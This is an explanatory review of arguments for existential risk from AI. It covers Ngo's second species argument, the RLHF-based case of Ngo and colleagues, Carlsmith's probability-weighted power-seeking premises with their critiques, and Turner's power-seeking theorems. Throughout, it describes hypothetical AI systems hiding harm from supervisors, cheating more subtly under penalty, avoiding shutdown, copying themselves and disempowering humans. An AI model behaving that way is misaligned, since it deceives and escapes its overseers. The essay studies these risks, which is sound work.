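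Russell offered a possible counterexample in the debate. Fossil-fuel companies were built to maximise profit, and nobody designed them to threaten humanity, but he argued that they had foreseen global warming, planned for it decades ahead and outmanoeuvred everyone else. On Russell's account, though, they did so much harm because they defended their position against people who tried to stop them, so the example includes something very like power-seeking. Christiano's story about measurement comes closer to a catastrophe from bad objectives alone, but even in that story companies capture their regulators.

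Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also separate the two premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their summary of the usual case, people fail to specify what they want, and AI systems separately acquire goals such as self-preservation. They add an intelligence explosion as a third step, which shows how closely people still associate it with the danger. Russell's version needs power-seeking, but it doesn't need an intelligence explosion as long as machines become much more capable than people by some route.

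### If the machine knows what we mean

The Midas story now looks dated, because a language model asked to tidy the house will not suggest cutting open the sofa to get at the dust. In a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge fairly well which outcomes people would value. If so, writing down human values had turned out to be much easier than researchers at MIRI had suggested, since a developer could use the model's judgement in place of a list of rules.

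The usual reply is that understanding a goal differs from pursuing it. A swindler may understand perfectly well what his victims want without trying to give it to them. Russell made this reply in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that the machine might well understand them, but argued that it would have no reason to avoid them unless its objective took them into account. Similarly, a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving.

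This reply doesn't fully answer Barnett, because he wasn't claiming that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand us. His point was about what developers can now specify, and he seems largely right about that. The pneumonia researchers would have benefited from a system that could point out that the asthma rule made no medical sense. But a developer who rewards one system for scoring well with another has again chosen something measurable, and the first system may learn to fool the second.

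The scientist Melanie Mitchell has gone further than Barnett. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. Her claim is about motives, and a model's knowledge of ethics is only limited evidence for it. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them in places without monsters.

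Russell's remedy is open to the same objection. Under his first principle, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and the off-switch game assumes that the robot already has this objective. Language models have made it easier to tell a machine what those preferences are, but developers would still have to make it try to satisfy them.

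## What is the case from first principles of 2020?

Russell's robots start out with an objective that somebody has given them. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, began a step earlier and asked what it would mean for a trained system to have a goal of its own. He called his case the second species argument, because it would leave humans in the position of Russell's gorillas. It makes four claims:

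1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo wrote that he was most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, assuming in each case that the earlier claims were true. He gave no probabilities. If, for example, the first to fourth claims had probabilities of 95%, 50%, 70% and 80% respectively, all four would have about a 27% chance of being true.

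### How human-level systems could add up to a superintelligence

Ngo defined intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, whether or not a system is motivated to use that ability. Developers can train a system separately for each task, much as engineers had to design each application of electricity separately. Or they can train it on some tasks and rely on it to generalise to others. Ngo expected task-by-task training to achieve a lot where data are plentiful, and to produce superhuman self-driving cars before training that relies on generalisation does.

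Ngo didn't expect that training an AI directly on the job would produce a chief executive. Reinforcement learning often takes billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks, there are few chief executives to learn from, and it seems virtually impossible to simulate a company along with its competitors and governments. An AI would have to learn the job as people do, by reusing skills it had picked up elsewhere. Ngo's example of this was GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word, which then did very well on other language tasks without being trained for them.

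Ngo defined superintelligence as AI that could outperform all of humanity working together, if humanity had no help from other advanced AI. One human-level system would fall far short of this, but Ngo thought a large group of them might qualify, and he considered a group the most likely form of superintelligence. If a company trains a system on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten chips to run, it can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. The copies could divide a hard problem among themselves and learn from one another's discoveries, an ability that Ngo credited for the rise of human civilisation.

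AI systems might also think faster than people. Transistors pass signals about four million times as quickly as neurons. At that ratio, a year's thinking would take eight seconds, though Ngo claimed only that a system might do years or decades of human thinking in minutes or hours. Ten thousand copies of a human-level researcher couldn't outmatch eight billion people, so the argument depends on greater speed or better-than-human skills as well as copying, but it doesn't require any one system to leap ahead.

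Ngo also disagreed with the usual picture of self-improvement. He thought that even a superintelligent system would struggle to make itself cleverer by editing its own neural network, which he compared to brain surgery. It would more likely design a better training process and put itself or a successor through it, and a shortage of computing power might slow this down. To trust that its goals would survive retraining, it would have to solve many of the problems that AI safety researchers are working on. Ngo thought this should make people more optimistic about solving them first.

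One reader objected that wanting a solution doesn't enable a system to find one. Another pointed out that a system might not care whether its goals survived. Indifference seems the bigger problem for Ngo's argument, because an indifferent system could go ahead at once, while one that cared about its goals but couldn't protect them would have a reason to wait.

### What makes a system an agent?

AI systems might gain power by seeking it as a means to other goals, by seeking it for its own sake, or without seeking it, because people give it to them. Ngo concentrated on the first possibility. He noted that instrumental convergence makes a system dangerous only if its goals are large-scale enough to benefit from more power and it would go to extremes to achieve them. He therefore needed to explain what it means for a system to have goals.

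A standard account says that an agent maximises a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. Ngo thought this told people nothing about what to expect from powerful AI, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. A stopped clock, for example, maximises one that gives top marks for showing ten past four. He proposed six abilities instead, each a matter of degree:

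| Ability | What a system with it does | What lacking it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that represents everything except itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer that only plans which sub-question to tackle next |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by their outcomes | A system that follows a rule whatever happens |
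| Scale | Takes account of effects that are distant or far in the future | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards one plan | A person torn between two desires |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan as circumstances change | A system that repeats a routine after it has stopped working |

A calculator probably has none of these abilities, while a satnav that steers drivers around traffic has a little consequentialism. Ngo could imagine a language model that answers questions no human can answer and still has none of the six. A system could have all six and be harmless if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

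A reader objected that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism just describe an optimiser, which still needs an objective from somewhere. Ngo agreed that the account needed much more work. Even so, the account is more useful than utility maximisation for predicting danger, because developers can check whether a system makes long plans or revises them.

Ngo thought systems wouldn't become agents just by becoming more intelligent, and that training would have to select for agency. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. Scientific research might therefore be easier to build into a machine than desires, which come naturally to us because evolution selected our ancestors for acting on the world.

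But Ngo saw reasons why developers might produce agents anyway. Training in a complicated, open-ended environment rewards systems that think ahead, especially if they compete with each other. Agents would also be more useful, because a system with the goal of helping its users understand the world could do more for them than one that only gives accurate answers. He therefore expected economic pressure to favour whichever workable training methods produced the most agency.

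### Would training produce large-scale goals?

Developers train AI systems on tasks much smaller than running the world, so training won't directly select for systems that care what happens in fifty years. Ngo thought such goals could still arise through generalisation. Some people care about distant centuries even though evolution never selected for it. Similarly, a system that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might come to want as many resources as possible. Developers would also aim for such generalisation, because an AI chief executive would have to weigh worldwide consequences over years or decades.

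One reader thought that even modest goals were dangerous, and cited Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics. The AI turns the solar system into a computer to work on it. Ngo answered that the example leaves out how developers give an AI a goal. They might reward it for every problem it solves, but if it never has a chance to seize resources during training, it may learn to solve problems by thinking about them rather than by any means possible.

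Ngo compared this with wanting a cup of coffee. Someone could order ten coffees to be surer that one arrives, but people don't usually think of the goal as getting coffee with the highest possible probability. And if Ngo had to bring about world peace before he could put a cup on a table, he would give up on the cup. He suggested that an AI system might treat all its goals this way. He conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps the wrong term, because the danger depends on both the goal and how an agent thinks about it.

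The reader pointed out that nobody trained humans to launch rockets either, so a strategy absent from training might still appear later. Another reader thought the two kinds of mathematician shared a goal and differed only in how much agency they had. Ngo's answer works well against Bostrom's example and Russell's robot that disables people to fetch coffee, but it also weakens Ngo's second claim. If goals usually keep their ordinary limits, an AI chief executive might want its company to prosper only in the ways that companies normally do.

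Ngo still worried because some people do pursue goals without such limits and developers have a commercial reason to want ambitious systems. These reasons make large-scale goals a serious possibility, but they don't show that training would produce such goals by default. A third reader compared this to Garfinkel's objection that dangerous designs can be possible even if nobody is likely to build them. Ngo liked the comparison but said he had mainly been looking for a better definition of agency.

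He acknowledged in his conclusion that he might have relied too much on comparisons with people. But he wasn't sure how else to reason about generally intelligent systems, because humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence, and any forecast about AI has to assume something about its motives.

### Outer and inner misalignment

Ngo's third claim is that AI systems would have the wrong goals, because human desires are complex and existing tools for shaping a system's goals are inadequate. Outer misalignment is much the same as objective misspecification, like the reward for removing dust in Garfinkel's example. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between what developers reward and the goal the system learns, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

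A perfect reward would fix only outer misalignment. Suppose developers scored every action of an AI office assistant correctly, but in every training exercise the right action was also the one its supervisor wanted. An assistant that had learned to do the right thing and one that had learned to please its supervisor would get identical scores. They would behave differently only when a supervisor wanted something wrong.

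For this reason, Ngo treated the reward as one of several influences on what a system learns, along with its training tasks and environment, rather than as a definition of the system's goal. This view improves on Russell's standard model.

### What decides who keeps control?

In the section on control in *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argued that general intelligence brings power through new technology and large-scale coordination, as it did for our species. But superior ability doesn't automatically bring control. Ngo doubted that a modern human who arrived in the Stone Age with only modern knowledge could take over the world. He also thought world takeover was very hard because powerful people usually act when they see their position eroding.

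Ngo defined takeoff as the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, and left its length open rather than assuming a sudden jump in AI ability. He thought that in the long run its length depends on whether an improvement in an AI researcher leads to a bigger or a smaller improvement in the successor it designs. Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear pile has the same kind of threshold.

Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement will eventually make AI progress much faster. He was far less sure when this would happen, and thought self-improvement might make little difference until AI was already superintelligent. He also listed reasons to doubt a sudden jump in AI capabilities, similar to those given by Christiano and AI Impacts.

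In Ngo's argument, the speed of takeoff affects which disaster is more likely. If one system could gain power fast enough through technological breakthroughs, the outcome might resemble Bostrom's scenario. Otherwise, many systems might gradually gain influence over companies and institutions, as Christiano described. A slower takeoff would also give people longer to react. Ngo named three other factors that would affect whether people kept control.

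One was transparency, because people could shut down a treacherous system if they could read its plans. Researchers can measure every connection in an artificial neural network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but their findings may become obsolete when designs change. They can also compare versions. If systems slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, smarter ones probably will too. But there might be no such warning if every system that realised treachery was possible also realised it wouldn't work yet.

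Another factor was how people deployed AI. They could run it on secure hardware and allow it only approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thought this would be significantly safer but expected a competitive market to put an AGI assistant on almost everyone's phone. With internet access, a misaligned superintelligence could copy itself widely, as in Ord's story.

The last was political and economic coordination. Ngo advised against counting on it, since countries had failed to coordinate adequately even on global warming. He thought they would agree more easily about AI if takeoff lasted decades and weaker systems misbehaved in obviously worrying ways.

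A reader objected that Ngo imagined people on one side and AI on the other, when people would very likely enlist AI systems against each other and would remove restrictions for fear that a rival would do so first. The objection seems right, and it makes coordination look even harder than Ngo suggested, though it also means that some systems would be working to stop others.

Ngo was more confident in this fourth claim than in either claim about goals, even though so much still depended on circumstances. He was assuming that superintelligent agents with large-scale, misaligned goals already existed, and by then people would have few advantages left.

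Ngo also thought people could take the argument seriously without being sure of all of it. He borrowed a comparison from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People should prepare even if they doubt that the message is real or that the aliens are hostile. Ngo warned against applying this reasoning to a probability far below 1%. If the risk were that low, he thought, researchers would probably need to clear up some basic confusions before they could start making AI safer.

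### What changed once language models had arrived

In 2020, Ngo's main example of how people might train AGI was an agent learning in a complex simulated world. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann based the argument on how developers were training language models. They faulted earlier accounts that focused on deep learning, including Ngo's own, for being very informal and engaging little with the technical literature.

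Ngo and colleagues assumed that developers would first train one large model on a great deal of data, such as text, mostly by having it predict missing parts. Developers would then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's behaviour and training rewards it for behaviour they would rate highly. They argued that if this process eventually produced AGI, it would encourage three dangerous properties.

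The first was a tendency to exploit mistakes in human judgement. RLHF rewards a model for getting useful results and for appearing harmless, and the easiest way to do both may be to hide any harm it does. A model can hide harm better if it has situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as what its supervisors look for. In a later revision, Ngo and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on subjects such as its own design and training. They acknowledged that answering such questions is only a step towards using the knowledge unprompted.

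Punishing bad behaviour may teach a model to misbehave more subtly. Suppose a model cheats crudely in 100 answers out of every 1,000, and its supervisors catch 90 of them. It cheats subtly in another 20, and they catch 2. They penalise every case they catch. Eventually the crude cheating stops, but the model now cheats subtly in 100 answers, and they catch 10. Detected cases have fallen from 92 to 10, while total cheating has fallen only from 120 to 100.

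The second property was having goals that extend beyond the situations in training. Ngo and colleagues described an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting more keys always helped. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. Better skills may not fix this kind of failure, because a system that predicts the results of its actions more accurately will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

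The third was power-seeking. A system with such goals might gather resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown, and RLHF would give it a reason to hide these tendencies until after testing.

The paper made the third claim of 2020 much more concrete by describing how a familiar training method could produce a wrong goal and then conceal it. It added less support for the second claim. Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how far such systems plan towards goals of their own. The agent with the keys carried its goal into a new situation, but that goal was only to collect keys in a toy environment.

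## What does the 2021 report on power-seeking AI argue?

Ngo ranked his four claims by how confident he was in them, but he gave no probabilities. In April 2021 Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each. He thought his analysis was probably most similar to Ngo's. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, where he worked, but presented its conclusions as his own. He posted it as a preprint in 2022 and later condensed it as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

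All six premises are about what happens by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The main arguments would also work for a later date, which would raise the estimate.

He left out much of the classic argument. His case doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves, on one actor dominating the world, or on any of the five kinds of takeoff he distinguishes. He also avoided describing AI systems as maximising a utility function, an idea that Ngo had found nearly useless for prediction.

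Carlsmith narrowed the subject from misalignment in general to power-seeking. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid, and a fault in its objectives makes it cut off one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to stop anyone from fixing it. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to get better at its task, or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread the way such a system would.

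Carlsmith was cautious about comparisons like Russell's gorilla problem, partly because people, unlike gorillas, design their successors. He also noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He still thought that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves was playing with fire, and the rest of the report assesses how likely it is to end in disaster.

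### The systems he was worried about

The premises concern what Carlsmith called APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system beats the best humans at some of the tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans to achieve its objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
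- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to show what it could do with more power, or with less.

A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo plans its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan when asked isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chose those words to promote an objective of its own.

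This standard is lower than superintelligence, since a system that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else could meet it. An APS system's objectives don't have to be long-term or stay the same in all circumstances, so Carlsmith's definition doesn't require the large-scale goals that Ngo was least sure AI systems would have. Ngo's doubt still matters to the question of how hard it is to build APS systems that don't seek power, because a system with modest, short-term objectives has less reason to seek it.

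Carlsmith called a system PS-aligned if problems with its objectives don't lead it to seek power in ways its designers never intended. A fully PS-aligned system would avoid such power-seeking on any physically possible input, while a practically PS-aligned one avoids it on the inputs it actually receives. If a company's accounting software would steal money given unsupervised access to the bank account, but the company never gives it that access, the software is practically PS-aligned but not fully.

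### The six premises and their product

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six hold.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% |
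| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 0.52 × 0.40 = 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.208 × 0.65 = 13.5% |
| 5. This goes on until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 0.135 × 0.40 = 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.054 × 0.95 = 5.1% |

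Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The last column also shows that he gave a 13.5% chance to a trillion-dollar disaster arising in the way the first four premises describe. People lose power for good in 5.4 of those percentage points and keep or regain it in the other 8.1, so on his numbers such a disaster would probably not end in a permanent loss of power.

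### Why people would build APS systems

Carlsmith offered little argument for the first premise. His 65% was a personal forecast that drew on other work at Open Philanthropy, including a study by Ajeya Cotra. She used the human brain and trends in machine learning to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and put the probability of this happening by 2070 at more than 65%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the probability of machines matching human intelligence by 2040 at 54%.

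In a 2017 survey of AI experts, the median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 50% or just over 30%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they asked about the full automation of labour by the same year, the median fell to 3% or 10%. Carlsmith gave these inconsistent numbers little weight and encouraged readers to use their own forecasts. A reader who was certain of the first premise and accepted the rest of his numbers would get a total of 7.9%, so doubts about timing are not the main reason his total is low.

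He gave three reasons for the second premise and relied most on the first, usefulness. Making a profitable product or running an experiment involves choosing actions by their likely results, and understanding the wider situation helps. The other two reasons were that training a general planner might be the cheapest way to automate tasks for which data are scarce, and that planning might emerge in a sophisticated system even if nobody wanted it. He counted all three as incentives. If flammable wood were the cheapest material for tables, furniture makers would have an incentive to produce flammable tables, even though no customer wants them.

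He gave this premise a 20% chance of being false because claims that a machine must do a task the way people do it have often been wrong. In 2021, for example, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the video game StarCraft planned at all, though someone might have expected these tasks to require high-level planning. Specialised systems might also end up doing most tasks.

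Specialisation wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, though. Carlsmith imagined a company that replaces its chief executive with several programs. One proposes plans and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides plans into tasks. None of the programs is trying to run the company, but together they plan strategically to make it money. People could do some of these jobs and so keep a check on the programs doing the others, but the company would save time by replacing those people too.

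### Why anyone would deploy an unsafe system

The third premise is mainly about the difficulty of alignment, but it also requires unsafe systems to look attractive. Carlsmith took seriously Garfinkel's point about cleaning robots, that people won't buy a machine that behaves badly. If engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, most people wouldn't fly, and an AI system that was obviously trying to seize power wouldn't sell either.

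To explain why people might still deploy a dangerous system, he imagined that scientists had engineered chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees will design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning military strategies if the rewards are right. But they don't care about helping people, and would take power for themselves if that got them more food and entertainment.

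When a pandemic begins, people face enormous pressure to let the chimpanzees design a vaccine. A candidate uses them to win a Senate seat, and rivals who refuse to use them lose their seats. The chimpanzees might be well contained and cooperate willingly at first. But as more people consult them about more things, they encounter opportunities that nobody planned for, some of which give them reason to seek power.

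The analogy works because sensible people could know that the chimpanzees are dangerous and still decide that they would lose too much by leaving them alone, especially if their competitors don't. It isn't evidence that AI systems will want power, since Carlsmith assumed that the chimpanzees do. It also doesn't show that competition must override caution. He pointed out that drug companies also gain by being first to market, but that regulation, legal liability and market forces may stop them from racing to sell unsafe drugs.

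### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

The trillion-dollar threshold in the fourth premise separates serious failures from the minor ones that come with any new technology. In 2021 dollars, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion and the Chernobyl accident about $770 billion, while one estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Many smaller events could also reach the threshold together, such as a hundred thousand thefts averaging $10 million each.

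Carlsmith gave this premise 65% because the earlier premises describe a world in which unsafe systems are tempting to deploy and safe ones are much harder to make. Many people would decide whether to deploy unsafe systems, and some would be careless. He was pessimistic about international coordination, given how countries had handled climate change. The remaining 35% covers the chance that people respond well to early failures, that the systems are too limited to do so much damage, or that developers avoid such a damaging mistake out of self-interest.

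He thought it far from certain that a disaster on this scale would lead to disempowerment. An AI system that seeks power won't necessarily get it, because being better than humans at something doesn't make it able to do anything that physics allows. It may need a chip factory that costs billions of dollars, or laboratory experiments that take months, and it may have to hide all this from people looking for it. It would also face defences that include other AI systems.

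No AI system has to overcome all of this alone. Carlsmith observed that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have hardly any say in what happens to them. Many AI systems of similar ability could likewise compete and bargain with one another while people lost their influence. He thought humans would be in a tenuous position if basically all the most capable APS systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most scientific and economic progress.

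Like Christiano's story, this route has a weak point in that it requires most of the capable systems to go wrong together. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise a 40% probability.

Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought very much about the sixth premise, that humans losing power would be an existential catastrophe. Someone might reject it because they expect AI systems to create a good future themselves. Carlsmith doubted that very intelligent beings would all come to recognise the same moral truths and act on them, since a program built to lose at chess will not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it becomes more intelligent. He found it harder to assess the ideas that AI systems might be kind because cooperation benefits them, or that their own happiness might make up for humans' loss of power.

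He also thought some AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and that sharing power with them might eventually be the right thing to do. He objected to people losing power by accident, before they understood what they were giving up. The 95% seems high for a question he had considered so briefly, but lowering it to 70% would only reduce the final estimate from 5.1% to 3.8%.

### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

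Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting a claim into many stages, assigning each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities until the claim looks unlikely. Carlsmith discussed three ways he could have made this mistake.

Reluctance to give any premise a very high probability can make the combined probability too low. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six premises, or 28% from twelve, however strong the evidence is.

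It is also hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. To judge the fifth premise, a reader has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and safe ones are still much harder to build. A reader who pictures the present world instead will give the premise too low a probability. Such errors compound quickly. Raising the probability of each of premises 2 to 5 by ten percentage points would double Carlsmith's estimate to 10.4%, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 2.1%.

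The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or one might escape from a laboratory before anybody decided to deploy it. Shah noted in his Alignment Newsletter that this makes the product of the six probabilities a lower bound on the risk. That holds only if the probabilities are right, and they could be too high.

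Carlsmith accepted that these biases were possible but did not think he should stop splitting the argument into steps. Some events require many things to happen, and a person who estimates the conclusion directly may forget how many. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better. One commenter on the draft, drawing on experience in forecasting, defended him on the grounds that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that breaking the question into steps often corrects this.

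Nate Soares of MIRI praised the report's reasoning in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He objected to Carlsmith's framing, in which a catastrophe happens only if six things all go wrong. Soares thought it was closer to the truth that people survive only if many things all go right.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made a similar objection using board games. Good players think about how to avoid losing on the next turn, but also about which positions would almost guarantee a win. For AI, such a position would be one in which nobody anywhere will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thought readers should ask how people could ever reach such a position, but that Carlsmith's premises led them to ask whether some particular set of systems would take over.

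Suppose thirty organisations can build APS systems, and each has only a 3% chance of ever deploying a dangerous one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The decisions would not be fully independent, since all thirty would benefit if alignment turned out to be easy. Also, not every dangerous system would cause a catastrophe.

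Carlsmith replied that a full account of winning positions would be too broad for his report, because it would have to cover the misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it is important to reach a position where nobody deploys such systems, and said the report could perhaps have stressed this more. Soares and Lifland seem right that the premises make it easy to overlook the number of organisations involved. Their objection is strongest against the probabilities for premises 4 and 5, where one careless organisation could make a difference. It is much weaker against premise 1, because whether people can build APS systems doesn't depend on everybody being careful.

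To test for some of these biases, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises:

1. People become able to build APS systems at an affordable cost: 65%.
2. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying: 35%.
3. Misaligned systems that people deploy disempower humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product, 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, is 4.6%, which he again rounded to 5%. The second number, 35%, is lower than the 40% he gave in the longer version because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. He thought unsafe systems would be less likely to look worth deploying without those incentives. He also rewrote both versions as lists of reasons why people might be fine, and arrived at about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

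The close agreement is weak evidence that using six premises did no harm, because Carlsmith deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent and acknowledged that he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version by then. Asking one group about three premises and another about six would be a better test.

He gave two more reasons his estimate might be too high. The story felt to him like a very specific prediction about the future, and he thought such predictions were generally wrong. Most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI, and he expected this had influenced him in ways he couldn't fully correct for. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

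## Would advanced AI systems seek power, and do the theorems prove it?

Carlsmith's estimate depends on the claim that AI systems with faulty objectives would tend to seek power. Bostrom, Russell, Ord and Ngo also rely on this claim, which is known as instrumental convergence. Several theorems appear to support it, but philosophers now dispute both the claim and how much the theorems support it. The theorems show that, under certain assumptions, most of the goals an agent could have would give it a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that training would produce those goals.

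### Carlsmith's informal argument

Carlsmith states instrumental convergence as a claim about APS systems. If such a system sometimes makes strategic plans towards a faulty objective, we should expect by default that it would also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. He reasons that power helps with almost any objective, nearly by definition. He suggests thinking of power in terms of options. An agent that can bring about a hundred outcomes is more likely to find one it likes than an agent that can bring about three.

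Simple systems have already learned to take control of useful objects. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to lock away the ramp the seekers used to get in. As Carlsmith points out, nobody tried to discourage the agents from controlling objects, so the experiment can't show how hard it would be to train such behaviour away.

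Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim that could turn out false. His electricity-grid system might plan cleverly to supply only one town and never consider seizing power. Training might instil this habit, since it will presumably penalise any power-seeking that people notice. But this sounded to him like "a delicate dance", because the system would understand the world well enough to see that gaining more power would help, and would have to keep ignoring that fact.

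Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that people do something similar, in that they rarely consider plans that involve murder. Carlsmith answered that murder seldom serves people's aims, partly because they object to it, and that he would expect them to consider it more often if it served their aims more often.

Many people also don't seem to want much power. Carlsmith replied that most of them have little to gain by seeking it, because their abilities are close to other people's, laws and social pressure restrain them, and many routes to power would violate their ethics. They behave differently when power is easy to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

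The argument that AI systems would seek power is about what helps an agent reach its objectives, so it isn't answered by LeCun and Zador's objection that evolution gave people a drive to dominate which machines needn't share. Carlsmith took seriously a stronger version of the objection, that humans were never bred to avoid seeking power, whereas developers will try to train power-seeking out of AI systems and may not find it very hard. He said this part of his case was one of the places where abstract concepts were most likely to mislead. He mentioned the formal work only in a footnote, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

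### What the theorems are about

Alex Turner, the critic of Russell's debate with LeCun, and several other researchers studied how often seeking power would be an agent's best plan. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), they gave what they called the first formal theory of the subject. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it in 2021.

Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. The model has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count less toward the total. A reward *t* steps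 away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [*V\*ᵣ*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V\*ᵣ*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy for the reward function *R* would earn starting from state *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to states with more POWER.

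Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or go to a hub, from which it can enter a library, a workshop or a garden and stay there for good. Let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. From the hub, the robot can choose the best of three rooms, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. The hub therefore has a POWER of 3/4, so going there counts as seeking POWER.

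Suppose the robot's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. The reward for passing through the hub then makes no difference, and the robot should head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three quarters of the orderings.

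The theorems use "most reward functions" in much this sense. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, list all the orderings of its rewards among the states, and count how many favour each action. They prove their results by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best in one ordering, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the library makes the library best, so the robot should go to the hub. Different orderings remain different after this swap, so at least as many must favour the hub as favour shutdown.

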